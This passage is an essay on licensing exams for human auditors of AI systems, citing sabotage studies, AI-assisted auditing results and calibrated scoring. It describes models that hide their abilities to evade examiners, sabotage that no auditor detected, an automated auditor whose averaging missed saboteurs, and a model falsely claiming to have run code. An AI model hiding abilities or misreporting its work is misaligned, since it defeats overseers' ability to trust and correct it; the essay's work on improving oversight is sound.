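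An exam that banned AI tools would test skills that assessors rarely use on their own, while one that allowed them freely might test only the tool. In the sabotage study, Fable 5.1 fully identified 31.8% of the flaws without human help, and the auditors identified 17.4%, so a candidate who copied the model's answer would have outscored most people who worked out their own.

Other evidence suggests that people and tools together can do better than either alone, at least on easier problems. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, help from AI raised the average share of successful attempts from 4.0% to 14.2%, though six people did worse with it. In Anthropic's game with overt saboteurs, the automated auditor flagged only one of the three in its summary. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual transcripts, but averaging over some 2,100 transcripts hid that evidence. The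 human auditor found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour.

The examination could have two parts that reflect that division of labour. In the first, candidates would use any tools they like and take responsibility for the result. In the second, they would receive the raw records and an AI analysis containing errors known to the examiners, and would have to say which of the analysis's conclusions they would sign. The second part tests the ability that a human assessor still has to supply, and it stays useful as tools improve if examiners keep replacing the errors with ones that current tools make.

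### Systems more capable than the examiners

Examiners can plant only the flaws they can think of. This hardly matters when testing a signalling technician, because wiring faults are not designed to avoid detection. But a model that deliberately hid its abilities might use a method no examiner had imagined, and a candidate who found every planted flaw could still miss it.

The sabotage study gives a hint of how fast performance might fall. The researcher who carried out each act of sabotage rated how easy it would be to detect. No auditor, human or AI, identified any of the flaws from the two attacks rated hardest to detect. Two attacks are far too few for a firm conclusion, and the auditors remained somewhat suspicious of these records. But the saboteur was an ordinary human expert, and a system that was better at research than its assessors could presumably choose its attacks at least as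 well.

Part of the remedy is to include faults that nobody planted. Kane and colleagues applied their method to two openly available models with known, unintended faults. Google's Gemma can appear distressed, but only after several exchanges, and a version of Alibaba's Qwen generates false claims of having run code. Other researchers had found these faults through extensive testing. Such cases can include faults that an examiner might not think to plant, but only ones that someone has already found.

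Examiners can also test whether candidates recognise when the evidence does not settle a claim. Some cases should have no findable answer, so that the correct response is to say so and state what further access would help. If candidates also had to give a probability that each verdict is correct, the examiner could score them on the squared difference between that probability and the result, counted as 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. A candidate who is 90% sure and right loses 0.01, one who is 90% sure and wrong loses 0.81, and one who says 50% loses 0.25 either way. Over many cases, a candidate who claims more confidence than they have does worse than one who admits to being unsure.

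A licence awarded on this basis should name the most capable kind of system that its holder's tests were based on. For more capable systems, an assessor could still report what they examined and found, but should not sign a conclusion that the system is free of hidden faults.
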